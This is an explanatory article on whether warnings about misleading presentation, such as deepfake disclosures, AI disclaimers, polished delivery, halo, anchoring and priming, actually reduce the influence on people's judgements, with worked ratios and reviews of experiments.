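# Does knowing that a presentation may mislead reduce its effect on judgement?

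## What the question means and how an answer is measured

People judge a claim partly by the evidence for it and partly by how it is presented. A confident speaker, a smooth paragraph, a familiar sentence or a realistic video can make a claim more believable without adding any reason to believe it. Researchers on persuasion, memory and judgement have measured this influence for decades, and many have tried to reduce it by warning people about it. Lawmakers now rely on warnings too. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, sound or video) to disclose that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) point out in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that such rules assume people can disregard what they saw if they know it is artificial.

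Correcting for a presentation that may mislead is harder than it sounds. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit, as he has done. It replies with four tidy, unhedged paragraphs that end with a statute number. A line under the text box reminds her that the assistant can make mistakes, which she has known for a year. She still has to decide tonight whether to send an angry letter, and it would be silly to ignore the answer because it is the best information she has. But how much should she discount the answer for its polish, and will she manage to do so?

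Presentation here means the features of a message that can change without changing its evidence, such as delivery, wording, confidence, repetition, images and layout. The polish of the tenant's answer is therefore presentation, while the statute number is evidence, because she can look it up and see whether it deals with deposits. A rough test is to imagine the same answer in clumsy prose, with the same statute and reasoning. If she would believe that version less, the difference came from the presentation.

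The line between presentation and evidence is not always clear. If a speaker sounds surer when he is right than when he is wrong, his confidence carries some information about the claim, and a sensible listener uses it. Video is even harder to classify, because a genuine recorded confession is strong evidence and a fabricated one is no evidence, though the two may look identical.

### Five degrees of awareness

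"Knowing that a presentation may mislead" can mean at least five different things, and experiments differ in which of them they produce.

1. A person knows in a general way that messages of this kind can mislead, as the tenant did before she typed her question.
2. She gets a general warning at the moment of judgement. This brings the knowledge to mind without adding anything about the message in front of her.
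3. She gets a specific warning, that this particular message is false, fabricated or meant to persuade.
4. She believes the specific warning.
5. She knows which way the message has pushed her, and roughly how far.

Clark and Lewandowsky showed people fabricated video confessions and used both general and specific warnings. The general warning read "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", while the specific one identified the upcoming video as a deepfake. Not everyone believed the specific warning. Across the three experiments, between 60% and 82% of the people who received it before a fabricated video agreed afterwards that the video was fake.

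That gap makes the results hard to interpret. If a warned group still shows the message's influence, perhaps its members cannot disregard something they know to be false, or perhaps a third of them never accepted that it was false. Researchers can look only at those who believed the warning, but because they can randomly assign a warning and not belief in it, the believers may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect their verdict.

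A person who believes a warning may still not know how large the bias is, and then she has to guess how much to correct her judgement. Someone can also know the direction and size of a bias without being warned. An editor may know, for example, that one contributor always reports crowds as twice their actual size, even if nobody has warned her about today's copy.

### Three groups and a ratio

Measuring how much a message influences people despite a warning requires three groups who all make the same judgement. One group never receives the message, another receives it without a warning, and the third receives it with one. Comparing the two groups that received the message shows whether the warning had an effect. Comparing the warned group with the group that never received the message shows whether any influence remains.

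Many studies leave out a control group of people who haven't seen the message. Clark and Lewandowsky found no true control condition in any of the earlier studies of deepfake warnings that they reviewed, all of which compared warned and unwarned viewers of the same video. Part of the reason is surely that researchers wanted to know whether a warning helps, and two groups are enough to show that it does. It is also hard to question a control group about a message they haven't seen, since "Is this man guilty?" is an odd thing to ask about a stranger. Clark and Lewandowsky got round this by showing their control group a version of the scene in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

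With all three groups in hand, the residual influence is a simple ratio, where J stands for a group's average judgement:

R = (J_warned − J_control) / (J_unwarned − J_control)

In an invented example, people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that a certain tea improves sleep. The average rating is 40 among people who saw no advertisement for the tea, 70 among those who saw the advertisement without a warning, and 52 among those who saw it with a warning. The advertisement raised the average by 30 points without the warning and by 12 with it, so R, the share of the effect that survives the warning, is 12/30, or 0.4. R would be 1 if the warning had done nothing and 0 if it had removed the whole effect. If the warned group had averaged 34, R would be −0.2, meaning that people had corrected too far.

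Without the control group, the study would show only that the warning lowered answers by 18 points. That would be the advertisement's entire effect if people who never saw it would have answered 52, but if they would have answered 20, nearly two thirds of the effect would remain.

*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested the debrief, the statement at the end of a study in which researchers tell participants that some of its content was false. The debrief comes after the message, so it corrects something already absorbed, but the design has the three groups. Misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points over a group that read placebo content. Among people who were debriefed before answering, the rise was 8.4 points, which gives an R of about 0.59. However, the 5.9-point difference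 between the misinformation groups with and without the debrief was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the 95% interval for R somewhere between 0.2 and 1.1, so the debrief may have removed most of the effect or none of it.

The ratio is also meaningless when the message has no effect to begin with, as in a companion experiment where false claims about election fraud did not shift the full sample. And because R comes from group averages, it cannot distinguish between individual responses that call for different remedies. An R of 0.4 could mean that the message kept two fifths of its influence on everyone, or that two in five people ignored the warning while the rest disregarded the message completely.

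### How much influence should remain

Any R above zero is a lapse when people know that a message is fabricated, though not necessarily in other cases. A fabricated message has no connection with the facts it appears to report, so Clark and Lewandowsky hold that people should discount it entirely, at least on matters of fact.

"Known" implies certainty, though, and a viewer may be less than certain. In the tea example, suppose she is 90% sure that the advertisement's evidence is invented. She should put nine tenths of the weight on 40, where she would be without the evidence, and one tenth on 70, where she would be if it were genuine. That comes to 43, an R of 0.1. The more she doubts the warning, the more influence the evidence may reasonably keep.

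Madsen, Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, raise this kind of doubt about research on the continued influence effect, which is the use of information in later reasoning after somebody has retracted it. Psychologists have usually called the effect irrational. Madsen, Desai and Pilditch built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, in which one reporter makes a claim and then the same reporter or a second one contradicts it. When the second report depends in some way on the first, the contradiction lowers the estimated reliability of the reporters, and belief in the original claim ends up above its starting level. They argue that the effect is irrational only if the two sources are entirely independent.

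Their experiment gives that argument mixed support. The 101 participants showed the effect when they answered questions about what had happened in a news story, but when asked directly for the probability of the retracted cause, they gave a lower one than the model recommends. The later journal article, *The rational continued influence of misinformation* (2020), adds that very few people could carry out the full calculation. So the model may justify some of the remaining influence without explaining how it arises, and the size of that influence depends on which question the experimenter asks.

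Most warnings, including the one under the tenant's text box, concern messages that only may mislead. Here the right amount lies somewhere between nothing and everything, and a small calculation shows where. Say that a source always asserts a claim when it is true, and asserts it with probability f when it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and hears the assertion should, by Bayes' rule, move to

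0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5f) = 1 / (1 + f)

If she takes f to be 0.2, she arrives at 83%. A warning then persuades her that the source is more careless than she had thought, and she raises f to 0.5. Her answer should drop to 67%. Without the message she would have stayed at 50%, so the assertion was worth 33 points before the warning and 17 after it, which means half the shift should remain. People like her who showed an R of 0.5 would be reasoning perfectly, but an experimenter might well interpret the result as evidence that warnings only half work.

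At f = 1 the source makes the assertion whatever the facts are, so the answer falls back to 50%, as it does for the known fabrication. Someone who already took f to be 0.5 learns nothing from the warning and should not change her answer, so her R should be 1. The tenant may be such a person. When a general warning has no effect on experienced users, they may have ignored it, or they may have started discounting the source's claims long before.

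A general warning therefore has no single correct R. Researchers have to find out what people believe about the source, as Madsen and colleagues did by collecting six conditional probabilities for every scenario. People do seem to use such beliefs. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people give more weight to messages from more reliable sources, and that they revise their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim is. Warnings are therefore most needed for plausible errors, which don't damage the source's credibility as outlandish claims do.

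How much a listener should discount a message also depends on what it contains. An advocate's bare assertion deserves a heavy discount because she would make it whether or not it was true, which puts her f close to 1. Facts that the listener can check may deserve a smaller one. If a salesman calls his car the safest in its class and adds that it earned five stars in a named crash test, his commission is a good reason to doubt the first statement but little reason to doubt the second. A study that treats both statements as a single message will count sensible belief in the crash test as a failure to resist persuasion.

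Even when facts can be checked, advocates choose which ones to present. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a prosecutor can make a rational judge convict more often by choosing what evidence to produce. Suppose that 30 defendants in 100 are guilty and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that points to all 30 guilty people and also to 30 of the 70 innocent, and reports its results honestly. Half of those 60 people are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, although the judge understands the procedure and reasons correctly. A fully informative investigation would have led to 30 convictions. Any discount that checkable facts deserve is for what the advocate arranged not to find out, and checking the facts will not reveal how large that discount should be.

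### Discernment and general scepticism

A warning can reduce R to zero for a false claim by making people doubt everything. For this reason, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) object to measuring only belief in false items in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They recommend measuring discernment, usually the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, and then examining each average separately.

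Suppose two warnings are tested on readers who rate true stories 70 and false stories 50. The first warning lowers the ratings to 60 and 40, and the second lowers them to 69 and 42. The first looks better if only false stories are measured, but it leaves discernment, the gap between the two ratings, at 20, while the second raises it to 27. The first warning makes readers equally more sceptical of true and false stories. Because true news is far more common than false, Guay and colleagues warn that such an intervention can do more harm than good.

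Real interventions can lower belief in true claims as well as false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the American sample, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered the rated accuracy of false claims by 0.14 of a point on a four-point scale and of true claims by 0.13. Only the fact-checks improved discernment there. In Poland, none of the interventions improved discernment, and ordinary coverage made it worse. The Hong Kong effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the American effects had disappeared a week later.

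The calculation with f explains part of this. A reader who learns that a source is careless should believe everything it asserts less, whether true or false, because the warning doesn't help her tell them apart. A general warning can improve discernment only if it leads her to do something more, such as looking up the statute. Readers also aren't especially gullible to begin with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news when asked to judge, and that they err slightly towards doubt.

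Subtracting one average rating from another has its own weakness, because the result depends partly on how people use the rating scale. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates this with Higham's marking. The average essay got about 70% in Canada, and when he moved to Britain he lowered his marks towards the local average of about 62%, without thinking any essay worse than before. In the paper's model, readers who separate true from false equally well produce a difference of 1.00 on a seven-point scale if they use all of it, and 2.18 if they mostly choose the two ends. R also comes from average ratings, so it has the same weakness.

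Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the ROC curve, which amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. This area barely changed across their modelled cases. The choice of measure has changed the conclusion about one well-known intervention, Bad News, an online game meant to inoculate players against fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* reanalysed all the available data with this method and found that, in all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

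## How people correct for an influence they know about

A person who believes a warning still has to adjust their judgement. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what this requires in their work on "mental contamination", in which mental processes that people cannot see or cannot control leave them with judgements they do not want. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem*, a 2002 chapter that updates their argument, gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer. She finds him arrogant and not especially brilliant, and argues against hiring him. Afterwards she wonders whether his race affected her impression. She can't easily find out, because she has no record of how she formed it.

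Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions people must meet to correct for a bias. They must be aware of the bias, want to correct for it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to change it.

Her error depends on which condition she fails to meet. If she never suspects that race played a part, or suspects it and doesn't mind, she doesn't correct her judgement. If she is mistaken about the direction of the bias, her correction makes it worse. If she has the direction right but misjudges the size, she corrects too little or too much. She may also know what correction to make but be too busy to make it. Gilbert and Osborne, in *Thinking Backward*, report that people whose attention is divided often fail to correct their impressions of someone for that person's situation. In one of their experiments, people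 made the correction later, when they were no longer busy, but a second experiment showed that this does not always happen.

A warning can therefore leave almost any amount of influence in place, and the early research supports this. In a passage from the 1994 article quoted by Econlib (2010), Wilson and Brekke survey studies that warned people about a bias or drew their attention to it. Awareness removed the influence in some of these studies, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

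### Correcting by a theory of the bias

*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes the flexible correction model, which Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed to explain how people choose a correction when they can't observe the bias. According to the model, people look for a possible source of bias, form or recall a theory about which way and how strongly it pushes them, and adjust their judgement by that much in the opposite direction. Because the correction depends on their theory rather than the actual bias, a wrong theory can reverse the bias, enlarge it, or create one where there was none.

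Suppose a teacher marks a talk by a charming student. She would have given it 60 without the charm, but the charm raises her first impression to 66. She knows that charm sways people and wants to be fair, so she subtracts the 15 points she guesses it added. Her final mark is 51, which is 9 points too low, whereas her first impression was only 6 points too high.

If b is the real effect of the charm and g is her guess, the error that remains is b − g. R, the share of the influence that survives, is (b − g)/b, or 1 − g/b. With b fixed at 6, different guesses give these results:

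| Her guess (g) | Final mark | Error | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | +6 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | +3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 51 | −9 | −1.5 |
| −6 (she thinks the charm put her off) | 72 | +12 | 2 |

Correcting makes the mark more accurate as long as her guess at the effect is between zero and twice its real size. She could believe that the charm was worth 11 points and still end up closer to 60 than she started. But when the real effect is zero, any correction makes the mark worse.

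Petty and colleagues had students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The speaker, who used to work at the rival University of Michigan, had either praised or insulted Ohio State's students in an interview. Just before giving their opinions of the exams, half the students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

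In the first experiment, with 120 students, those not given the instruction liked the proposal more when it came from the likeable speaker, by 0.53 on a standardised scale, although this difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. Those given the instruction liked it more when it came from the dislikeable speaker, by 0.30. Most of the change came from students who had read the dislikeable speaker's insults and, when given the instruction, made allowances for him. Strong arguments had the same advantage over weak ones with or without the instruction, which suggests that it didn't simply make people read the speech more carefully.

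The second experiment varied how much thought people gave to the speech. Some students were told that the exams might start the following year. Others were told that the exams were ten years off, and had to keep a seven-digit number in mind while reading. Without an instruction to correct, the likeable speaker had a large advantage among the distracted readers (12.14 against 6.00 on a scale from −16 to 16) and almost none among the attentive readers (9.00 against 8.43). Attentive readers who were given the instruction corrected anyway, though they had little to correct, and the dislikeable speaker persuaded them more than the likeable one did. Each of the eight groups contained only seven people, so the experiment shows that this can happen but is a poor guide to how often it does.

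About halfway through that experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, an average of 4.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 7.5 before the match. The instruction to be unbiased had no effect on them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the explanation that Petty and colleagues suggest is believable: people may not correct for a dislike that they think is justified.

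### Warnings about the halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their separate qualities. It is probably the classic bias closest to the subject of presentation, because a likeable manner can make everything else about a speaker seem better. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was warm in one, saying that he enjoyed discussion with his students, and cold in the other, saying that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust them to do the reading.

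The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, and most of those who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half the first group liked his accent, while a large majority of the second disliked it. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more when playing the warm part, the researchers showed both tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically. This check couldn't rule out a change in his accent, so the evidence on accent is a little weaker.

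When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of the students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected these ratings, most said that it had not. They asked others whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold interview said that these had made them like him less. These students had reversed cause and effect. A student who believed this and wanted to be fair would raise her opinion of the lecturer to make up for her dislike of his accent, but would not correct her biased rating of the accent itself.

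These students had no warning about the halo effect. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort did warn people in a 1981 study, *The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed*, but the warning did not protect them. The Wilson–Brekke model can explain this failure. People can learn from a warning that halos exist and which way they shift ratings, but a viewer still won't know how many points of her rating of an accent came from the accent itself.

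The halo effect has held up well, at least in its broad form. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* calls it very robust and widespread, and cites research across 11 regions of the world in which people judged attractive faces to be more confident, intelligent and trustworthy. Its title also indicates that there are exceptions. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports a later experiment in which merely telling students that a lecturer was warm made them judge him a more effective teacher. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn’t look like a philosopher. . .?*, asked 246 people to recall a happy or a sad event before they formed an impression of someone, and found that good moods strengthened the halo effect while bad moods eliminated it. Mood may change how people take in information to begin with, which is different from correcting an impression they already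 have.

### Warnings about anchoring

An anchor is a number that pulls a later estimate towards itself. Wilson and colleagues used one to test forewarning. They asked 408 students how many physicians the local phone book listed, a question the students knew little about. Before estimating, all students except those in a control group copied down an identification number of about 1,930, supposedly chosen at random, and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Although a random number is barely a presentation, it makes a good test because it contains no information about physicians, so a perfectly corrected estimate should show no effect from it.

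Most of the groups that received the number also received a warning. Students read that a number in their heads could influence their answers, saw an example, and were told to "be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you". Some warnings left out the direction of the influence, others correctly described large numbers as raising estimates, and one falsely described them as lowering estimates. The researchers also varied the timing of the warning, from before students saw the number to after they had given a first estimate.

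No version removed the effect. Students who never saw a number guessed 219 physicians on average. Groups that were correctly warned about the direction of the effect before they compared the number with the phone book averaged between 487 and 539. One group gave its first estimate before receiving any warning, and if its average of 745 is used as the unwarned figure, R is between 0.5 and 0.6. This calculation is rough because a few very high guesses can change these averages a lot, and the researchers found no significant difference between any two groups that had seen the number.

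People still tried to correct. The group that gave its estimate before the warning lowered it afterwards, but not far enough. Members of the group given a false warning believed that the number had pushed their estimates down, and they averaged 641, significantly more than the students who had the direction right. As the flexible correction model predicts, people adjusted their answers according to what the experimenters had told them about the number's effect.

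These warnings failed to remove anchoring, an effect that the review chapter *Anchoring effect* describes as "strikingly pervasive and robust", with examples from price estimates, legal judgements and negotiation. People who already know the answer seem to be less affected. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues with 116 students, a random number affected estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations only among those who said they knew little about the subject. Later studies have disputed whether experience protects people in general.

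In experiments published in 2005, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that forewarning helped when people had come up with the starting number, or anchor, themselves, but not when the experimenter supplied it. People generate their own anchor when, for example, they use water's boiling point at sea level to estimate its boiling point on a mountain. Epley and Gilovich reasoned that people deliberately adjust away from a number of their own that they know to be wrong, and that a warning can make them adjust further. A number from someone else, they argued, works by bringing to mind reasons why it might be right, and more effort doesn't remove those reasons. The first half of this explanation is now in some doubt. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction, and it proposes discarding the current version of the adjustment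 account. If the distinction holds, warnings about messages are less likely to help, because the starting point in a message nearly always comes from someone else.

### Reminders of priming

People corrected too little for anchors, but the best-known case of correcting too much comes from research on priming, which means bringing an idea to mind so that it influences a later, unrelated judgement. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had 83 students classify tones as high or low and write down the words that came before them. For half the students, some of the words meant "friendly" or "helpful"; for the other half, some meant "dishonourable". After a page of arithmetic, all the students heard about Thomas, a research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, which can be seen as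 helpful or dishonest.

Before the story, half the students answered four questions about the tone task, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. The questions did not mention bias. They only reminded people that the words had been there. The students later rated how much they liked Thomas, and the averages on a nine-point scale were:

| | Friendly words | Dishonourable words |
|---|---|---|
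| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without the reminder, friendly words gave Thomas an advantage of 1.15 points. With it, they put him at a disadvantage of 1.35 points. R can't be calculated in its strict form because there was no group with neutral words, but dividing the second gap by the first gives about −1.2. The reminder reversed the influence and made it slightly larger, which Strack and colleagues had not predicted.

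They suggest two ways a person might make such a correction. She can judge Thomas again from the story alone, if she can find enough in it that the words have not influenced. Or she can keep her impression and adjust her answer on the scale by however much she thinks the words affected it. The second method is easier, but it depends entirely on her theory of the bias. It also leaves her impression of Thomas unchanged, so the original influence may affect her answers to other questions about him. The students' own written descriptions of Thomas offer weak evidence of this, from only about 20 people in each group: the reminder removed the difference between the two groups but did not reverse it.

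A bigger difficulty is that the priming effect itself may barely exist. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated a classic experiment in which reading sentences about hostile acts was supposed to make people see hostility in an ambiguous character. Twenty-six laboratories tested 7,373 people, and the main analyses covered 5,610 of them. On one of the two measures, any effect was tiny, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16 points. On the other, the difference was 0.08 points in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and could easily have been chance. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that current methods do not produce a priming effect that researchers can routinely detect.

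The replication used a different priming task from the one with the tones and did not test reminders, so it doesn't directly refute the reversal. But it makes a result from 83 students much harder to rely on. If the words had no real influence on anyone, the reminded students may have corrected for a bias they only imagined, as Ohio State's attentive readers seem to have done, or the whole pattern may be noise.

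The evidence for overcorrection doesn't come only from priming studies. *Overcorrection* describes a study in which people compared two job candidates. The first had two positive letters of recommendation, and the second had two positive letters and a negative one that later turned out to be irrelevant. The valid information about both candidates was the same, but people preferred the second. Strack and colleagues mention a similar result from a mock trial, where jurors who learned that a piece of incriminating evidence was invalid thought the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it.

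People correct too little for numbers and too much for words or bad references, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to people's theories about what influences them. Most people find it plausible that unkind thoughts could sour their view of a stranger, but hardly anyone believes that an identification number could change their estimate of how many doctors there are in town. According to the Econlib post, economists would be inclined to take a mixture of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of rationality. That would be reasonable if the errors were scattered at random around the right answer, but less so if each kind of influence has its own characteristic error, because a person who often meets the same kind will then be wrong in the same direction every time.

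### The bias blind spot

People can accept that a warning is true but not that it applies to them. Emily Pronin and colleagues named this tendency the bias blind spot. People think they are less affected by biases than others are, including biases they agree are common. Many people similarly believe that advertising works mainly on others.

After their anchoring experiment with 408 students, Wilson and colleagues asked each student how far the identification number had influenced their own answer and other people's answers, on a scale where 5 meant no effect. The averages were 5.23 for themselves and 5.53 for others, a small difference. Students' ratings of the number's effect on other people varied with the warning they had received, from 4.92 after the false warning to 6.06 after the warning given latest. Their ratings of its effect on themselves did not vary reliably with the warning.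 Students who said that the number had no effect on them were wrong as a group, since they guessed 365 physicians, two thirds more than the students who never saw a number.

Trying harder to be accurate may even make the blind spot worse. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. When the prize depended on the question about physicians, students thought the anchor had influenced them less than it had influenced other people. When the prize depended on a different question, they thought it had influenced them more. The anchor's actual effect was much the same in both cases. Only 22 of the students had seen an anchor, so the result needs repeating, but it is plausible that people who try to be fair will feel they have succeeded.

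Pronin explains this by saying that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, but judge others by what they do. Ms. Green may remember nothing about race from the interview, only that the candidate seemed arrogant, but she would remember the same thing if the bias had made him seem arrogant. The students who watched the Belgian lecturer were equally sincere. They were untroubled when Nisbett and Wilson explained the halo effect to them afterwards, probably because each assumed it had happened to the others. One woman insisted that she had made up her mind about the man's appearance before he started talking.

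Nisbett and Wilson concluded that we should be suspicious when people say they can judge independently, even if they are honest and disinterested, and that those who write rules on blind review and conflicts of interest should take this into account. When scripts are anonymous, for example, a teacher doesn't have to estimate how much a student's charm has affected the mark.

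## Confident and polished speakers

An examiner can mark a script without seeing the name on it, but an audience can't hear a talk without its delivery. The most famous demonstration of what delivery can do is a 1970 lecture to a group of medical educators, called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The speaker, presented as Dr Myron L. Fox, was an actor who knew nothing about the subject. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had coached him to turn a magazine article on game theory into an hour of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, and to deliver it with warmth and authority. After the lecture, he took questions for half an hour.

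The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups, bringing the total to 55 listeners, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. The listeners liked the lecture. According to the magazine Significance, everyone in the first audience said that Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said he had organised his material well. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that a good enough performance can give people the illusion of having learned something.

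That conclusion went beyond their data. Everyone heard the same lecture, so there was no control group to show how people would have rated the same nonsense in a flat voice, or a sensible lecture with the same jokes. The organisers had also introduced Dr Fox as an authority, and his title may have impressed people as much as his manner did. Ware, one of the original researchers, soon pointed out a more basic gap in a paper with Williams, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974). Nobody had asked the listeners whether they had learned anything, or tested them to find out.

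Forty years later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to several groups of students and asked whether they had learned anything from it. The students liked Dr Fox as much as the first audiences had. They still liked him when the researchers left out the introduction presenting him as a world expert, and when the researchers warned them that people tend to agree with the statements in a questionnaire. Students who had studied game theory said the content was meaningless but he was engaging and entertaining. Yet most students in every group said they had learned nothing new from him.

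Peer and Babad take this to rule out the illusion of learning. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, similarly reports that almost all the students denied having learned anything. Both overstate the result a little, because Strømsø (2016), in *Forførende entusiasme*, a Norwegian review of research on the effect, found in the detailed results that about 30% of the students thought they had learned something. Most people can apparently enjoy a speaker without believing he has taught them anything, but a sizeable minority may not make the distinction.

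### Fluent and halting lectures

To isolate the effect of delivery, researchers have to keep the content the same. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students’ Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment that used two videos, each about a minute long, of the same lecturer delivering the same script. In the fluent video, she faced the camera and spoke confidently without notes. In the halting one, she hunched over a desk, read from her notes and stumbled over words.

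Students rated the fluent lecturer 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5. The two groups remembered about the same amount, but those who saw the fluent video had predicted that they would remember about twice as much as they did. Those who saw the halting video predicted their results fairly accurately. A common explanation is that when something is easy to follow, people mistakenly think they have learned it.

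The illusion also appeared with a 31-minute lecture. In the fluent version, the lecturer moved around, gestured and varied their tone, while in the halting version the same person read from notes in a monotone and rarely looked up. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but they scored no better on a test, whether they took it immediately or a day later. Both groups did better than 15 people who took the test without seeing the lecture, so they had learned something.

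The results were less consistent when students could hear the lecturer but not see her. In 2016 Carpenter and colleagues used a 22-minute lecture on signal detection theory. All the students saw the same animated slides. Half heard a woman speak calmly and confidently, and the other half heard her say "um", pause awkwardly and trail off. They then predicted their scores on a 20-question multiple-choice test. Witherby and Carpenter, in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, later gave the same recordings to students watching on their own computers. In their second experiment they also made the slides harder to read for half the students, but this made no difference, so the last row below averages over both versions.

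| Setting and time of test | Fluent: predicted | Fluent: scored | Halting: predicted | Halting: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, about a minute later | 62% | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| Laboratory, 10 minutes later | 44% | 56% | 48% | 62% |
| Laboratory, a day later | 63% | 60% | 57% | 52% |
| Online, about a minute later | 53% | 61% | 48% | 54% |
| Online, about a minute later, two slide qualities | 54% | 56% | 52% | 55% |

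Delivery had no significant effect on students' predictions in any of the five experiments. When the results are roughly pooled, weighted by number of students, fluent delivery raised both predictions and actual scores by about 2 points. Each figure could easily be 3 points too high or too low, but there is no sign that fluent delivery made students overestimate their scores.

Fluent delivery did affect students' vaguer judgement of how well they had learned the material. On a five-point scale, the fluent group gave higher ratings in the last three experiments: 3.32 against 2.77, 2.67 against 2.20, and 2.76 against 2.36. In the first of those three, the fluent group had learned more. The higher ratings in the other two look more like an illusion, since the differences in test scores were small enough to be chance. It makes sense that delivery would influence this rating more than a request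 to predict a test score, which makes people think about how hard the material was.

Carpenter and colleagues similarly suggest that predictions were accurate because a difficult subject and detailed slides give students plenty to go on besides the lecturer. In the experiment with a one-day delay, only 33 of the 91 students said they had relied strongly on the lecturer when making their predictions. Of those 33, the students who had heard the fluent version expected much higher scores than they got, while those who had heard the halting version did not. Among all the students who heard the fluent version, those who said they had relied more on the lecturer were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.34. These findings depend on students knowing what influenced them, and Nisbett and Wilson's students did not know, though they had theories about the Belgian's accent.

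*Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* reports that students in an actual course who found their instructor more fluent also rated their own learning more highly. This is harder to interpret than the experiments, because students who have learned a lot may remember the teaching as smooth as a result.

### When lively delivery helps

Polished delivery can also help people learn. In the experiment with the day's delay, students who heard the fluent lecture scored 60%, against 52% for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. Witherby and Carpenter also mention a 2020 study by Miko Wilford and colleagues, in which fluent delivery improved learning itself, as an exception to the usual pattern.

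Older evidence comes from Dr Fox. Ware and Williams hired the same actor to record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The full script made 26 teaching points, and two shorter versions made 14 and 4, with stories and digressions to fill the time. He delivered each script once in a lively, humorous way and once flatly. The researchers randomly divided 207 students among the six recordings, without introducing the lecturer, and then gave them a 26-question test and a rating form. The average results were:

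| Teaching points | Test score, lively | Test score, flat | Rating, lively | Rating, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 58.0 | 48.7 |
| 14 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 59.1 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 34.4 |

Lively delivery raised test scores, and it explained more of the variation in them than the amount of content did. Students who heard four points from the lively lecturer did as well as those who heard all 26 from the flat one. This suggests that the test measured more than what students had learned, since most of the questions were about points the first group had never heard. Ware and Williams acknowledge that a lively lecture may have made students try harder on the test.

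The ratings support the original worry about Dr Fox better than the 1973 study did. When the delivery was lively, students rated the lecture about equally whether it contained 26 points or 4. When the delivery was flat, they rated the 26-point lecture well above the 14-point one. In a 1982 meta-analysis of 12 such studies, which Strømsø summarises, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry also found that delivery had a substantial effect on ratings but a much smaller one on learning. Content had a substantial effect on learning but a much smaller one on ratings.

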